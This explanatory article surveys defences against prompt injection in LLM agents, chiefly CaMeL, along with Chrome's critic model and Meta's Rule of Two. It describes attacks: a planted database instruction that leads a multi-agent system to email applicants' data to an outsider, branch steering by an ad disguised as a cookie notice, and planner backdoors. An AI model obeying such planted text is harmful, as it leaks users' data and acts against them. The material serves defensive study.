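The CaMeL team tested the design on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack accounts, and 35 attacker goals. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks while solving about as many tasks as an ordinary agent.

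According to Garby and colleagues, two attacks counted as successes in that evaluation. In one, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had changed the file. The CaMeL team considers this kind of attack outside the design's scope. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, which the benchmark's automatic scoring wrongly counted as obeying the attacker.

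Later tests confirm the security but find a much higher cost in usefulness. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks, with and without policies:

| Model | Policies | Ordinary tasks solved | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

The attack counts include only runs that finished. There were 16 banking tasks, each run three times, so the true success rate with policies could plausibly be from about 11% to 64%. Other tests also found low success rates. In one cited by Garby and colleagues, CaMeL with policies solved 7 of 21 Slack tasks. On the full benchmark, *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but solved only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw's own design, a rival to CaMeL,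 solved 59, and its developers may have had less practice getting good results from CaMeL.

Policies account for only part of the drop in tasks solved with CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any policies on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, using several agents at once. Averaged over five models, the share of tasks solved was 21.6 percentage points lower than for the same agents without CaMeL. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the drop was 13.4 points.

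Most of these failures arose because the planner had to finish its program before receiving any data. An ordinary agent can add a step when it finds an unexpected result, but a CaMeL agent can only take steps already in the program. In some cases an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby ones, and the program continued as if the dates matched. The researchers also had to describe each tool's output format, because the planner couldn't otherwise write code to handle the results.

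Separating the models stops most of the attacks in the banking tests. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool that the user's task would never require, so a program written in advance would not call it. Policies matter most in the other 47, where the attacker could succeed by changing a value, such as the recipient of a payment the user wanted to make.

### Agents that talk to each other

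Many companies divide work among several agents, and protecting each one with CaMeL doesn't necessarily protect the whole system. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent coordinated a database agent and a notification agent. They planted an instruction in the database, then asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants over Slack.

The database agent and the coordinator correctly treated the planted text as data. But the coordinator then put its summary into a message to the notification agent, which treated everything in the message as its user's request. That agent's planner read the planted instruction and wrote an extra line that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The planted text therefore changed what the system did, even though each agent followed its own plan.

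The remedy is to give the agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter blocks anything that came from a tool from entering the instruction channel, and the receiving planner gets only the names of the data. In a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with separate channels. The extra channel lowered task success on the maintenance tasks by only about 3 points.

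Without any protection, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in this test. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that it is immune, because attackers who could adapt their methods succeeded against every leading model tested in a large competition.

### Agents that use a screen

CaMeL seems a bad fit for an agent that operates a computer through its screen, since such an agent normally looks at the screen before each click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a program in advance to handle every situation it could foresee, such as a browser that is already open or a cookie notice that blocks the page. These programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 calls and 4 branches for AgentDojo.

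The researchers report that the design keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance. That figure comes from 109 tasks, apparently those that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve without protection. The isolated version solved 62 of them (57%) in at least one of five attempts, but only 31 (28%) on the first. The 28% is the better guide to everyday use, because a user can't always start again after an agent edits the wrong file.

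Token use rose to 1.88 times that of the unprotected agent, compared with 29.6 times for Fides, a similar design from Microsoft that calls the planner again at every step.

Foerster and colleagues also show that an attacker can misdirect an agent without adding a step to its plan, which they call branch steering. They disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice. The agent's plan was to dismiss any cookie notice, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and landed on the attacker's website. Policies are little help, because the same click action could close a notice or delete a file. The extra checks they tried, such as asking another model whether the click looked right, failed against some attacks or blocked too much legitimate work.

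### Simpler patterns

An operator can isolate untrusted text without building an interpreter. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, think it unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer reliable safety with current language models. They recommend narrower agents, built so that untrusted text can't trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six patterns:

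| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Get it to pick the wrong action from the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model commits to its tool calls before reading outside text | Change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misjudged |
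| Dual LLM | Willison's two models | Supply false values |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Supply false values that the policies allow |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's message before the model writes its answer | Influence the search that the message set off |

The kitchenware shop could use the action selector for most customer requests. Its model would choose between actions such as "show the latest order" and "start a return", and ordinary code would carry out the choice for the logged-in customer. A planted review couldn't affect the choice, because the model would never read it. But the assistant also couldn't tell customers what reviewers think of the kettle.

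The shop could use map-reduce for that. One model would read each review and return a score from 1 to 5, and ordinary code would average the scores. A hostile reviewer could get their own review scored as a 5, but they could also do that by writing a glowing review.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use ten case studies to argue for these patterns, but they don't measure how many tasks an agent could no longer complete under each one. To get those figures, a shop would have to test the patterns on its own customers' questions.

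### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a rule that a developer can apply without drawing up policies for each tool. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three shouldn't act without supervision, usually a person's approval. Meta based the rule partly on Willison's lethal trifecta, but the rule's last property also covers changes that do damage without sending data out, such as deleting files.

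The shop's assistant has all three properties if it reads reviews, looks up orders and pays refunds. The shop could keep reviews out of the sessions that handle refunds, or have staff approve each refund. But the customer's own messages are also untrustworthy input, so on a strict reading, the refund tool would still need its own checks even with the reviews removed.

Meta allows an agent to change which properties it has during a session. For example, it could browse the web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems, which prevents the theft of internal data. Meta acknowledges that the rule, like the trifecta, doesn't prevent misinformation, and that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail if the user confirms a warning without reading it.

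### Sandboxes, permissions and approval

A sandbox limits which files, programs and websites an agent can reach. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend one for every agent, along with least privilege, giving each agent only the access its task requires. Even a harmless-looking tool can be too powerful. For example, the standard command for finding files on many computers can also run programs on those files, so the researchers suggest replacing it with a tool that can only search.

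Neither measure is enough by itself. A sandboxed agent that analyses a salary database can't damage the company's servers, but it may still reveal salaries in a chart. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised.

Many designs fall back on human approval when the software can't decide. In 2023 Willison expected this to fail, because people want an assistant to spare them tedious work and would soon learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. The CaMeL paper lists user fatigue among the design's limitations. Willison mentions that even a security researcher, Troy Hunt, fell for a phishing email in 2025 while jet-lagged.

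An attentive person can also miss an attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that many users wouldn't understand the commands an agent asks them to approve, and that an attacker could hide stolen data in an email using invisible characters. Checking an email is even harder on a smartwatch or through a voice assistant. These arguments draw on experience and related research, and don't establish how often people approve harmful actions by agents.

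CaMeL can reduce the number of approval requests because its policies approve routine actions automatically. If the assistant asks only about unfamiliar recipients, the user may see one request a week and read it properly.

### What Chrome adopted

CaMeL's clearest influence on a widely used product is in Google's Chrome browser, whose agent can shop and fill in forms for the user. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a "User Alignment Critic", a separate model that checks each action before the browser carries it out. The critic receives a description of the proposed action but no unfiltered web content, and it can reject an action that doesn't serve the user's goal. Parker says the two-model pattern and CaMeL partly inspired the critic. Google Cloud also credits CaMeL.

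Unlike CaMeL's planner, Chrome's planner reads web pages, so a planted instruction can change the plan. Chrome relies on the critic to detect this, but the critic is itself a language model making a judgement, so Chrome doesn't have CaMeL's control-flow integrity. Reading pages does let Chrome's agent respond to what it finds there.

Chrome also sets fixed limits on its agent, which needs the user's confirmation before visiting certain sensitive sites, such as banks, and can't open web addresses made up by the model, since these could carry private data. The full design has separate lists of websites that the agent may read and websites where it may also click and type, but the first version kept only the second list. Google hasn't published success rates for attacks on the complete system, so outsiders can't compare it with CaMeL.

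### What isolation leaves open

CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so it does not protect against jailbreaks. If a customer asks the shop's assistant for something forbidden, the planner receives the request directly and may comply. Tallam and Miller propose screening the user's request first, but a persistent attacker could get past that filter too. Context minimisation helps a little, because it removes the customer's wording before the model writes its answer.

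Isolation also doesn't guarantee that a summary is accurate. If a supplier's email contains a false claim, or an instruction to leave out a price rise, the reader may produce a misleading summary. The interpreter can show that summary to the user without breaking any policy, and the user may then make a bad decision.

Foerster and colleagues assume that the attacker can't modify the planner. If the planner has a backdoor in its weights, it may write the hostile command into the program itself, and the interpreter will treat that command as the user's request. A policy could still block the command. Isolation makes such a backdoor harder to trigger, because a phrase on a web page never reaches the planner. But if the trigger is an ordinary phrase, such as a company's name, it could easily appear in the user's own request.

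In some tasks, the next step depends on untrusted text. An assistant told to do whatever a colleague's email asks can't plan its actions before reading the email. In the banking tests, one task was to read a file and follow its instructions. The planner wrote a program with a branch for each tool, so it could carry out any instruction it found. This gave control back to whoever wrote the file. With the policies off, an attack succeeded without departing from the plan, because the plan allowed everything.

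### The price of a guarantee

Willison described CaMeL as the first credible defence he had seen that doesn't just add more AI. Schneier (2025), in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security*, also thought it looked like an important advance. Supporters also see a privacy benefit, since a company could rent a powerful planner and run a small reader on its own machines, so the text of its emails and files never passes through an inference provider.

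With policies on, CaMeL solved only 30% to 38% of tasks in the later tests, and few people would want an assistant that fails at most of what they ask. Better planners should recover some of the loss, judging by the smaller drop for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They can't recover all of it, because some tasks require actions that a strict policy forbids, such as paying a bill to an account number taken from an email.

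Garby and colleagues propose a compromise, an agent that lets the planner state in advance which untrusted values it will accept. When the user asks it to pay a bill, the planner can accept the account number from the bill before the agent opens the file. With GPT-5.2, this agent solved 75% of the banking tasks, twice as many as CaMeL with policies, and across three models only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. Both involved a payment file that the attacker had replaced. The weakness is that nothing in the design stops the planner from accepting too much.

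Isolation may well reduce a general assistant's usefulness too much at present. The case for it is much stronger for a narrow assistant like the shop's, which needs only a few actions, most of which a developer can write out in advance.

Benchmarks also overstate how useful the unprotected agent would be in practice. They score it as though it could safely send every email itself, but a careful operator would have someone check those emails first. If CaMeL's policies let most emails go out without a check, CaMeL could save its user more time than the unprotected agent, even though it completes fewer kinds of tasks.
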